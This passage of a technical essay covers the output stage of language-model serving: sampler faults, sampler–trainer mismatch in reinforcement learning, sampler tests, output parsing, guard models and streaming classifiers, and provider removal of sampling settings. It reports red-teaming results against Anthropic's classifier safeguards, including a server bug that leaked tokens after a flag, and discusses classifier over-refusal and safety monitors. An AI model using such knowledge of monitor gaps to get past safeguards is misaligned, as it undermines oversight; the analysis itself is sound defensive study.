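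Anthropic rolled back the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3. It then switched to exact top-k and moved some operations to 32-bit precision, which reduced efficiency slightly. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems.

During the investigation, engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact sampling can be fast too. Like EPIC, it adds random noise to the logits and keeps the token with the highest total. Each chip can do this for its own share of the vocabulary and pass on only its winning tokens, and the result is still exact. In vLLM, this cut the time per token by up to 10%.

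### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Small errors in token probabilities can matter more in reinforcement learning than in a chatbot, whose users may never notice them. The sampler usually runs on an inference server such as vLLM, separate from the trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs give the same tokens different probabilities. *P1-VL* (2026) attributes this to differences in precision, optimisation and GPU routines. The update formula assumes that the replies came from the trainer's distribution, so the mismatch biases the update.

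Importance weighting corrects the bias by multiplying each sample's contribution by p/q, where p is now the trainer's probability and q the sampler's. Suppose the trainer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the sampler gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the expected reward without weighting is 0.4. Multiplying A's reward by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 raises this to 0.6, which is the expected reward under the trainer's distribution.

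Real mismatches are much smaller than this, but the weight of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, and that one reply can dominate the update. P1-VL therefore uses a masked version, which leaves out replies with extreme weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves out a reply only if it scored below average and its probabilities have drifted too far.

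Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by training a model on mathematics problems in three ways:

| Training run | KL divergence between sampler and trainer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Spiked around step 318 | Collapsed at about the same time |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Rose smoothly |
| Identical arithmetic in both programs | 0 throughout | Rose smoothly |

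This is one run of each kind, so it shows that the mismatch can ruin training but not how often it does. The mismatch also doesn't explain every collapse. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports a run in which the reward fell while the correlation between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities rose slightly, from 0.938 to 0.955. In that run, the share of episodes cut off by the length limit rose from 29% to 39%.

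Weighting can't correct the mismatch caused by truncation, because no weight can restore a token that the sampler never draws. DeepSeek-V3.2 still truncates during training to keep very unlikely tokens out of the sampled replies, and its trainer applies the same mask as the sampler.

DeepSeek says that combining top-p with this mask preserves language consistency, but gives no figures. *Stale but Stable* says that MAI-Thinking-1 also reuses the sampler's mask. The paper's own runs, with truncation switched off, had a KL divergence of about 0.001. Neither paper compares training with and without the mask, so the size of the mask's benefit remains unknown.

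Recording the sampler's choice of subnetworks and its token IDs also helps keep the programs aligned. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore records which subnetworks processed each token during sampling and uses the same ones in training, which its developers call crucial for stability. *T1* (2026) does the same, and also trains on the token IDs that the sampler drew instead of converting the text back into tokens, since the same text can split in more than one way.

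### A test procedure

The most direct test is to give the sampler a fixed set of logits, draw many tokens and compare their frequencies with probabilities computed by hand or by a slow, simple program. Using saved logits keeps the network's rounding out of the test. The chi-squared statistic summarises the comparison:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

For three tokens, the statistic for a correct sampler averages 2 and exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 tests. Drawing the replacement from p, the speculative decoding mistake described above, would give about 270 after 10,000 draws. Ruiz and colleagues ran this test on their sampler with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 10 million draws, and found no significant difference from a standard sampler. With a vocabulary that large, the tester should pool tokens whose expected count is below about five, because the statistic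 is unreliable at such low counts.

Rare faults take more draws to detect. Suppose a sampler loses the top token in 1% of draws from the five-token distribution. After 10,000 draws the statistic would average about 6, far below the threshold of 18.5 for five tokens. After a million it would average about 180. A single draw is enough to prove an error if it produces a forbidden token or, at temperature 0, any token without the highest logit. These tests have to run on the production hardware and at many batch sizes, since Anthropic's fault appeared only at some batch sizes.

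Benchmarks are a weak substitute. Ruiz and colleagues also ran their sampler on 1,319 GSM8K questions, and it scored 89.4%, compared with 88.4% for the standard sampler at the same settings. The difference wasn't significant, but each score had a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the test couldn't have revealed a small fault.

Each processor needs its own test, and then a test in combination with the others, because two correct steps in the wrong order give a wrong result. These are the expected probabilities for logits of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0:

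| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.429 | 0.260 | 0.158 | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on A | 0 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Ban on A, then top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9, then ban on A | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |

A server can also implement the same step in more than one way. Wang and colleagues checked their vLLM patches against exact values like these and found that some draft models used a separate sampler path, where two of their rules changed the acceptance test but not the replacement draw. Tests should therefore cover speculative decoding on and off, and every type of draft model in use. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a way for auditors to verify inference on someone else's server despite small numerical differences, and outlines an extension to speculative decoding.

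The log for each run should include the settings that the server actually applied, not just those that the user sent. Models can come with their own defaults. Qwen3's are a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, and Wang and colleagues had to override such defaults before they could measure anything at temperature 1. A complete log also records:

- the versions of the model, server and GPU software, and the type of GPU
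- the order of the processors, with all masks, biases and penalties
- the draft model and the acceptance rule
- the random seed, the batch size and the token IDs
- the log-probabilities after processing, which are the ones a trainer needs for importance weights

A model's score varies between runs even when the sampler is correct. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 AIME problems, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Averaging 16 runs with different seeds reduces this to 2.3 points. More seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 problems, so a report should give the spread across seeds separately from the margin of error across questions. Results at temperature 0 also need repeated runs, unless the server uses batch-invariant routines, because a single run may show only one of 80 possible replies.

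## Parsing, filtering and rewriting the output

After sampling, software converts the token IDs into text and separates the reasoning, the answer and any tool calls. It may also check, block or rewrite the text.

### Partial characters and stop strings

Many tokenizers split text into bytes, not characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most emoji take at least four, so an emoji can span several tokens. If a server converted each token to text separately, it would print a replacement symbol for every fragment, so servers hold incomplete bytes until the rest of the character arrives.

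A streaming server should similarly hold back any ending of the reply that matches the beginning of a stop string, and release it if the next characters don't fit. For example, if the stop string is "Question:" and the reply so far ends in "Quest", the server should wait, because it can't take those five letters back if "ion:" follows. A token can also contain both the last character of the answer and the first character of the stop string. The server then has to cut inside the token, so the token IDs no longer match the delivered text exactly.

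### Separating reasoning, answers and tool calls

A parser uses a reasoning model's markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in "thinking" blocks, followed by the answer in text blocks. According to Anthropic, thinking can also appear between tool calls. A parser that treated everything after the first end marker as the answer would show that later reasoning to the user. If a reply reaches its length limit before the end marker, the parser should return an empty answer and report the limit.

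To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. The parser converts these into a structured request, and the calling program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its visible reply instead of producing a structured one when a developer turns its thinking off. For example, if a user asks for train times, the reply might contain the text of a search request. The turn completes normally, but no search runs. The leaked text also stays in the conversation history, where it affects later turns. The problem is most common in work that relies heavily on tools, such as search.

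Anthropic recommends leaving thinking on at low effort, which performs better than turning it off for most tasks and costs about the same. If thinking must stay off, the developer can tell the model that it may write a short sentence before a call and that it should say so when no tool fits. A grammar for tool calls doesn't help if the server applies it only after an opening marker and the model leaves the marker out. A developer can look for the failure by searching visible replies for tool names followed by arguments. Running the calls found this way would be risky, though, because the user may have asked for an example of a tool call.

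### Guard models

An output filter can be a list of forbidden words, a small trained classifier or another language model. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes word lists and similar rules as fast and transparent but brittle. A guard model, a language model trained to judge text, can take more of the meaning into account. When it flags a reply, the program can block the reply, remove the offending part or generate a new reply.

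Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are free to download. The standard version of Qwen3Guard reads a finished reply and writes a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial. The verdict is also generated text, so it has to be parsed. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, extracts it with regular expressions. A product that does the same needs a rule for verdicts that don't match the expected form. The cautious choice is to treat the reply as flagged.

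The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. To find examples, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a looser model and collected the texts that the two models labeled differently. An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guards by F1, which is high only if a guard catches most harmful replies and most of its flags are correct.

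| F1 on replies | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | Reasoning text | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B, strict | 85.0 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 87.2 | 70.5 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Qwen's published averages are slightly higher because they use whichever mode did better on each set. This choice matters more for user prompts, where the 8B model's published average of 90.0 falls to about 86 if either mode is used for every set. That is just below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard. The Qwen team also built the reasoning set and trained its guards on similar text.

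Guards differ partly because they define harm differently. The 8B model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompts, but 91.4 and 76.0 on the Aegis prompts. Operators therefore need to test a guard on examples labelled according to their own policy.

### Finished text or a stream

A guard that waits for the end can judge the whole reply, but the user sees nothing until then. A streaming classifier judges the text as it grows and halts the reply when its score passes a threshold. The server can add a buffer, which delays every token before the user sees it. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, a 500-token reply turns harmful after token 200, and the classifier flags it at token 260:

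| Tokens held back | Delay before the first word | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 60 |
| 50 | 1 second | 10 |
| 100 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| The whole reply | 10 seconds | 0 |

The best buffer size depends on how quickly the classifier reacts, which an operator can measure on labelled replies.

Streaming also gives a classifier more chances to be wrong. The streaming guards tested in *NExT-Guard* (2026) classify a reply as unsafe if they trigger at any point. If a guard had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each token, it would wrongly stop 4.9% of harmless 500-token replies. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token and is only modestly less accurate than the standard version, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

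*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language, and had a language model generate examples from it to train two classifiers. One checks the input, and the other reads the output and predicts at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful.

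Their prototype was robust but unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They invited people to attack it, 405 in all, and the attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No one reported an attack that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One attack had seemed to succeed, but an implementation error had let the server send up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Tests should therefore check that the server stops sending text when a reply is flagged, as well as checking the classifier.

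An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, lowered the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions.

### When harmful output is rare

Output filters have the same problem as watermark detectors: when what they look for is rare, most of their flags can be wrong. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A million outputs contain 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

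s · h / (s · h + f · (1 − h))

where h is the share of outputs that are harmful, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here that is 1.9%. On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, 99.5% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Its F1 would be 97 on the benchmark and about 4 in production, so benchmark scores say little about how many users a filter will wrongly block.

To make half the flags correct without catching less harm, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of its original value. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more harm. If a higher threshold caught 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless ones, the filter would make 70 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. It would miss 25 more harmful outputs than before and wrongly flag 4,900 fewer harmless ones. That may be acceptable when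 the filter targets rude language but not when it targets weapons.

A second check avoids much of this trade-off if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second check is assumed to also catch 95% of the harmful outputs it receives.

| Per million outputs | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second filter with independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
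| Second filter that repeats half the false alarms | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |

The second filter runs on only about 5,100 outputs. Even if it used 100 times as much compute per output, it would add only half the first filter's total compute. The first filter's threshold can also be lower when a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in Anthropic's successor system. They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. "Mix equal parts of both" is harmless in an answer about paint but may be dangerous in one about cleaning products. They then put a lighter classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the heavier one. The lighter classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange, but because it read all the traffic,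 it still accounted for 77% of the classifiers' total compute.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden states that Claude has already computed. In an example with an open 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Like DoLa, a probe requires access to the hidden states.

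A probe that judges a stream has to score partial replies, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the positions where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag.

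If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. On a set of attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits the finding that the combination performed better than either alone.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
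|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly cheaper to run, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on only 13 weaknesses found in the first system and one in the final system. If the final system were no better than the first, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in its 198,000 attempts.

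Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But an updated version of its old design had already reached 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the new architecture. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which let more than 99% of them through. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least four in five of the remaining refusals would be mistakes.

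### Drafting, criticising and revising

A program can have the model improve a bad reply instead of blocking it. The model writes a draft, and the program then prompts it once to find faults and again to revise. These steps repeat until the draft passes or the program reaches a limit.

Having the model judge drafts and replace those it rejects helps only if it judges better than chance. Suppose 20% of drafts are bad, and the model rejects 80% of the bad drafts and 10% of the good ones. If each rejected draft gets one replacement, which also has a 20% chance of being bad, the share of bad replies falls from 20% to 8.8%. If the model instead rejects half of all drafts at random, the share stays at 20%.

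Judging text can be easier than writing it, because the judge sees the whole text and makes only one decision, while the writer commits to each token before the rest of the sentence exists. A model loses this advantage if it lacks the knowledge needed to detect the error. In their survey, Si and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a model recognises a request as unsafe but answers it anyway.

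RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) judges a reply while the model is still writing it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, use the following search:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The program follows a promising one and asks the model whether the resulting text is harmful. It asks twice, with the answer options in opposite order, and averages the scores, which run from −1 for harmful to +1 for harmless.
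3. The program updates the value of every step on that path, adds further continuations at its end, rewinds to the starting point and searches again.
4. When the most-visited first step has a high enough value, or the search reaches its limit, the program adds that step to the reply.

To decide which continuation to follow, the program picks the one with the highest

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the continuation's average score so far, p its probability under the model, n the number of times the search has visited it, and N the total visits to all candidates. The constant c is 2. Suppose continuation A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2, and the program has tried A once and scored it −1. A now gets −1 + 2 × 0.8 × 1/2, or −0.2, and B gets 0 + 2 × 0.2 × 1/1, or 0.4. The search therefore tries B next, even though A is more probable under the model.

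The test used questions that can provoke harmful answers, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Li and colleagues also had each model generate 500 replies and select the one it rated best, a form of best-of-N.

| Model | Accuracy when judging its own text | Harmless replies, ordinary | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
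| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

The small models' judgements were barely better than chance, and choosing among 500 of their replies barely helped. RAIN's gains of about 5 points for these models may be partly noise, because the rounding of the percentages suggests about 200 test questions, which would make 5 points roughly one standard error. The 30B model recognised harmful text far more often and gained much more. LLaMA-2 70B judged its own text correctly 98% of the time.

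RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on the three large models that Li and colleagues timed, most of which were base models from 2023 without safety training. Its advantage over revising a finished draft is that the server can stream each step once the search has chosen it. RAIN is the only rewriting method in the 27 papers that Si and colleagues surveyed, and they didn't test it themselves.

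A separate critique step may be unnecessary for some newer models. Anthropic tells developers to remove double-checking instructions from Claude Opus 5 prompts because the model already checks its work, and the instructions add cost without improving results.

### After a block

Anthropic's API returns a classifier's block as a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. Retrying the request on the same model usually produces another refusal. Cases in which the model itself declines also appear as refusals, but a classifier's block can include a category, such as cybersecurity or biology.

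According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can have the API retry a blocked request on another model. What happens next depends on when the block came and how the server delivers the reply:

| | Without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | Empty refusal | The second model answers |
| Block partway through a stream | The developer should discard the partial text | The second model continues from the partial text |
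| Block partway through, no streaming | The developer should discard any partial text | The second model starts afresh |

In the streaming case, two models each write part of the reply. If the first model started a call to a tool on the developer's side, the developer has to drop that call from the history. The API then sends later turns straight to the second model for about an hour. If the second model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal.

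Fallback makes sense when most flags are wrong, because a user with a harmless request still gets an answer, though usually from a less capable model. If the request was harmful, the weaker model can give less help and may have its own safeguards. Anthropic doesn't use fallback for every category, and it blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning instead.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also read files, search results and memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch to another model. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. If the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again.

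Evaluators need to record each switch to a fallback model, or they may credit one model with another's answers. Inspect, the testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets them choose the fallback models. If every model declines, Inspect reports the final refusal and its category, if one was given.

### What the text can and can't reveal

An output check works best when the evidence of harm is in the text, as with a slur, a home address or instructions for making a weapon. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, datasets disagreed more about which prompts were unsafe than about which replies were. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets allow a borderline question because the answer may be harmless.

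A model's reply doesn't show what the reader intends to do with it. A security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may need the same code. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security and life-science work can trigger its classifiers. It therefore uses information that the reply doesn't contain, by running verification programmes for people in both fields and considering how much it trusts an account.

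The harm from a tool call can also depend on what it acts on. A command to delete a folder is routine if the folder holds temporary files, but disastrous if it holds a company's only customer records. To distinguish these cases, a check needs information about the folder's contents, and it has to finish before the program runs the command.

Slow checks make this harder. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the reasoner asynchronously so the user doesn't have to wait. A chat product can remove a message after such a check, but can't recall an email an agent has already sent. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model uses tools in products for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. For irreversible actions, limiting the tool's permissions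 is more dependable than judging the text, because an agent without permission to delete a folder can't delete it, whatever the model writes.

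## Why the stage gets less research than training and prompting

Wang and colleagues write that most attempts to match a model's output to what users want happen during training. Whether the output stage is neglected depends on which work counts as research on it.

### What the paper counts show

Wang and colleagues give no count of training papers to compare with their own list of 58 works on decoding. The size of that list also changes a good deal with the definition:

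| What the count includes | Works |
|---|---|
| The whole list | 58 |
| Without parallel and speculative decoding | 39 |
| Also without tree and beam search | 34 |
| Also without methods that enforce constraints | 29 |

The last two steps involve some judgement, because a few methods both search and enforce a constraint. The list omits watermarks, temperature and the common truncation rules, so a broader definition would raise the total well above 58. Only two of the works date from 2025. That probably reflects when the list was compiled, since power sampling, XGrammar-2 and the dispute over repetition penalties are all from 2025 or 2026.

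Si and colleagues collected 27 papers on making models more trustworthy without training. Sorted by the dates they give, the papers fall into two periods:

| Where the method acts | August 2023 to February 2024 | May 2024 to May 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Internal | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Output | 6 | 1 | 7 |

This sample excludes training papers, so it can't show that training gets more research. It contains equal numbers of input and output papers, so it doesn't show that prompting gets more either. Moving one borderline paper, Self Defense, from input to output would put output ahead. The sample does show a shift towards editing models' hidden states.

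The sample is also narrow. Si and colleagues left out work on efficiency and general capabilities, as well as any method that trains an auxiliary component, which excludes most guard models and many reward-guided decoders. Of the 27 papers, 22 aim to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks. Only two of the seven output methods, DoLa and ROSE, also appear among Wang and colleagues' 58, so neither list is close to complete.

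There is better evidence for the narrower claim that researchers propose many output methods but seldom study their side effects or how they interact. Only 8 of the 27 papers measured running time or memory, and Si and colleagues found that few looked at over-refusal or interference with watermarks. Default settings also get little scrutiny. The usual repetition penalty dates from 2019, but Hollows measured the effect of its arbitrary zero point only in 2026.

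### Four explanations besides access

Training can build the gains from an elaborate sampler into a model's weights, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did with power sampling. A company has a reason to do this because it pays for training once but pays for the sampler on every request. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 checks its work without a separate prompt.

Training can't take over every function of this stage, however. It can make valid JSON very likely, but only a mask can guarantee it, and a filter has to work when the model's training has failed. The explanation therefore fits contrastive and reward-guided decoding better than constrained decoding or output classifiers. Commercial APIs have likewise dropped temperature while keeping structured output and adding classifiers.

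**Small or hard-to-measure effects don't fully explain the gap.** Noisy results are hard to build on, and the min-p dispute turned largely on whether the tests could detect any difference between samplers. But prompting attracts a great deal of research even though small changes in wording can alter a model's score. Noise can even increase the number of papers, because it gives every new sampler a fair chance of looking best. Some output effects are also large and easy to measure, such as the share of replies that fit a schema.

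**Much of the work appears as serving engineering.** The order in which vLLM and llama.cpp apply their processors is in manuals and source code, not in papers. Surveys that cover only trustworthiness or exclude efficiency will miss this work. In the counts above, a third of Wang and colleagues' list consists of methods for saving time, which supports this explanation. Speculative decoding and mask compilers do have a substantial research literature, though. Researchers who work on these and researchers who study model behaviour publish for different readers, which may be why few papers examine, say, a watermark together with a grammar and a draft model.

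**Extra passes cost money.** ROSE roughly doubled the time per token, and best-of-16 needs 16 replies. But cost can't explain the lack of work on temperature, biases or masks, which add almost no computation. Customers also pay for extra computation in other forms. The GPT-5.6 part of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a "pro mode" that does more model work to improve reliability and returns one final answer. OpenAI doesn't explain how it works. If it generates several drafts and selects among them, it is an output-stage method that outsiders can't study.

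### Does lack of access explain it?

Prompting works on any model that accepts text, while most token-level methods need access to the logits. Si and colleagues count this as an advantage of prompting, which developers can use with commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude. Researchers who want many people to use their methods therefore have a reason to work on prompts.

The dates in their sample suggest that limited access isn't the main cause. Of the 12 papers from May 2024 onwards, 10 use methods that edit hidden states, which requires deeper access than editing logits. Researchers could do that work on open-weight models, which also give them the logits. The companies made their broadest cuts to the sampling settings in 2026, after every paper in the sample had appeared. Lack of access explains why outsiders don't test these methods on the leading commercial models, but not why they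 chose to edit hidden states rather than logits on open ones.

### How the sampling settings disappeared

OpenAI's reasoning models were the first to stop supporting sampling settings. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists models from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and notes that the reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. GPT-5.2 allowed them only with its reasoning effort set to "none". Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* report that GPT-5 mini and nano accepted only a temperature of 1. A mirrored copy of a Microsoft page also lists repetition penalties, log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported by reasoning models.

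OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless the effort level is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't use these settings with those two models at all.

Access to log-probabilities had already become unreliable. One developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four models and found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. If a request set the number of alternatives but not the option that adds log-probabilities to the reply, the reply came back normally, without log-probabilities or a warning.

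Anthropic tightened its rules in two steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, accepts temperature or top-p but not both in the same request. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Opus models return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed a new tokenizer and more thinking at high effort as changes worth planning for, and it covered the sampling settings in a migration guide instead. The rule continues in the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which tells developers to omit all three settings.

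Google followed in July 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. Google says the change applies to all future Gemini releases and that later generations will return an error if these parameters are set. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the values now used as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. Custom frequency and presence penalties already cause an error.

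Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models also reject prefilled replies, so researchers can no longer use these models to study how a model continues from a chosen opening.

None of the three companies' migration guides explains why the sampling settings were removed. A plausible reason is that developers tune reasoning models for one setting, and Google had already warned that a temperature below 1.0 could cause loops in Gemini 3. Fixed settings also leave fewer combinations to test for safety. Companies may have another motive for restricting access to log-probabilities, since detailed scores can reveal facts about a model's weights.

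### Effort as the replacement

The providers now offer a setting for how much a model reasons before and during its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI call this setting "effort", and Google calls it "thinking level". *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's version in November 2025.

| Model | Custom temperature or top-p | Effort or thinking levels | Default |
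|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Error | Low to max | High |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | To be omitted; some values cause an error | Low to max | High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Low to max | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with effort at "none" | None to max | Medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Includes medium and high | Medium |

Raising the reasoning effort changes the context from which the model answers, and therefore the logits, while temperature changes only how tokens are drawn from them. Someone who wants 20 different openings for a story needs more varied draws, which longer reasoning won't necessarily provide.

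Effort levels are also hard to use as a scientific variable. A temperature of 0.7 has the same mathematical meaning on every model, but "high" effort on one model isn't comparable with "high" on another. Anthropic changed the number of tokens each effort level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it advises developers to repeat their tests. Lower effort on Opus 5 reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, and the highest level can cause overthinking on simple tasks.

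For more consistent output, Google suggests a system instruction with explicit rules. This can make the preferred wording more probable, but the sampler still draws at random. Suppose a reply contains ten steps at which the model splits its probability 80% to 20% between two tokens, and the top token is certain at every other step. At Gemini's fixed settings, both tokens survive truncation, so the reply follows the top token throughout only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Greedy decoding would do so every time, apart from rounding errors. An instruction that sharpened each split to 96% to 4% would also make the reply follow the top token throughout, because top-p at 0.95 would then remove the less likely token. But developers can't see the probabilities, so they can't tell which steps need sharpening.

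### What developers object to

The longest public complaint is an anonymous post on Google's developer forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*. It argues that companies need low temperatures for consistent customer service and data extraction and high ones for advertising copy, and that game developers need to tune the randomness so that characters seem natural without becoming erratic. It adds that researchers need to report exact settings so that others can repeat their work, and that safety researchers need to test a model across a range of temperatures. The post also objects to the lack of a transition period and proposes giving verified, paying developers the full range of settings. Another user replied that they had moved to GLM 5.2, which still accepts temperature and top-p.

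The post wrongly says that Gemini is the only major API without these controls and that Claude Opus 4.8 allows full control. Anthropic had removed the controls one version earlier. The post also treats temperature 0 as a guarantee of identical replies, which most servers never provided. Its argument about testing a range of temperatures is stronger, since changing the effort setting or the prompt can't reproduce that experiment.

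In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer makes the same complaint about timing for Claude, writing that the change deserved a deprecation window and asking how others now handle tasks that used temperature 0. A few forum threads show that some developers had built products and tests around the old settings, but they can't show how many developers the change affects.

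### What outsiders can still do

A customer can still have the provider enforce a JSON schema on most of these models. Claude Fable 5.2 is a partial exception, because Anthropic doesn't offer structured output on it to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. The model also rejects requests that force it to call a tool. A developer can only ask for the call in the prompt. If the model makes the call, the API can enforce the format of the arguments.

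Methods that need only finished text still work. A customer can filter replies with a guard model, have a second model revise them, or generate several and choose one by vote. On Gemini 3 models, each candidate now takes a separate request because Google no longer supports the option that returned several at once. The customer also can't raise the temperature to make the candidates more varied.

Providers still use the output stage themselves. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 may pause for several seconds mid-reply while classifiers check for cyber or biology misuse. An outside tester can time the pause and record whether the reply resumes, but can't see the classifiers' scores or thresholds.

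Outsiders can still change every step from the logits onwards only with open-weight models. These models are enough for studying how a sampler works or whether a grammar harms reasoning. But a result on an open model may not hold for a closed one with different training, and it can't show whether a commercial server is working correctly.

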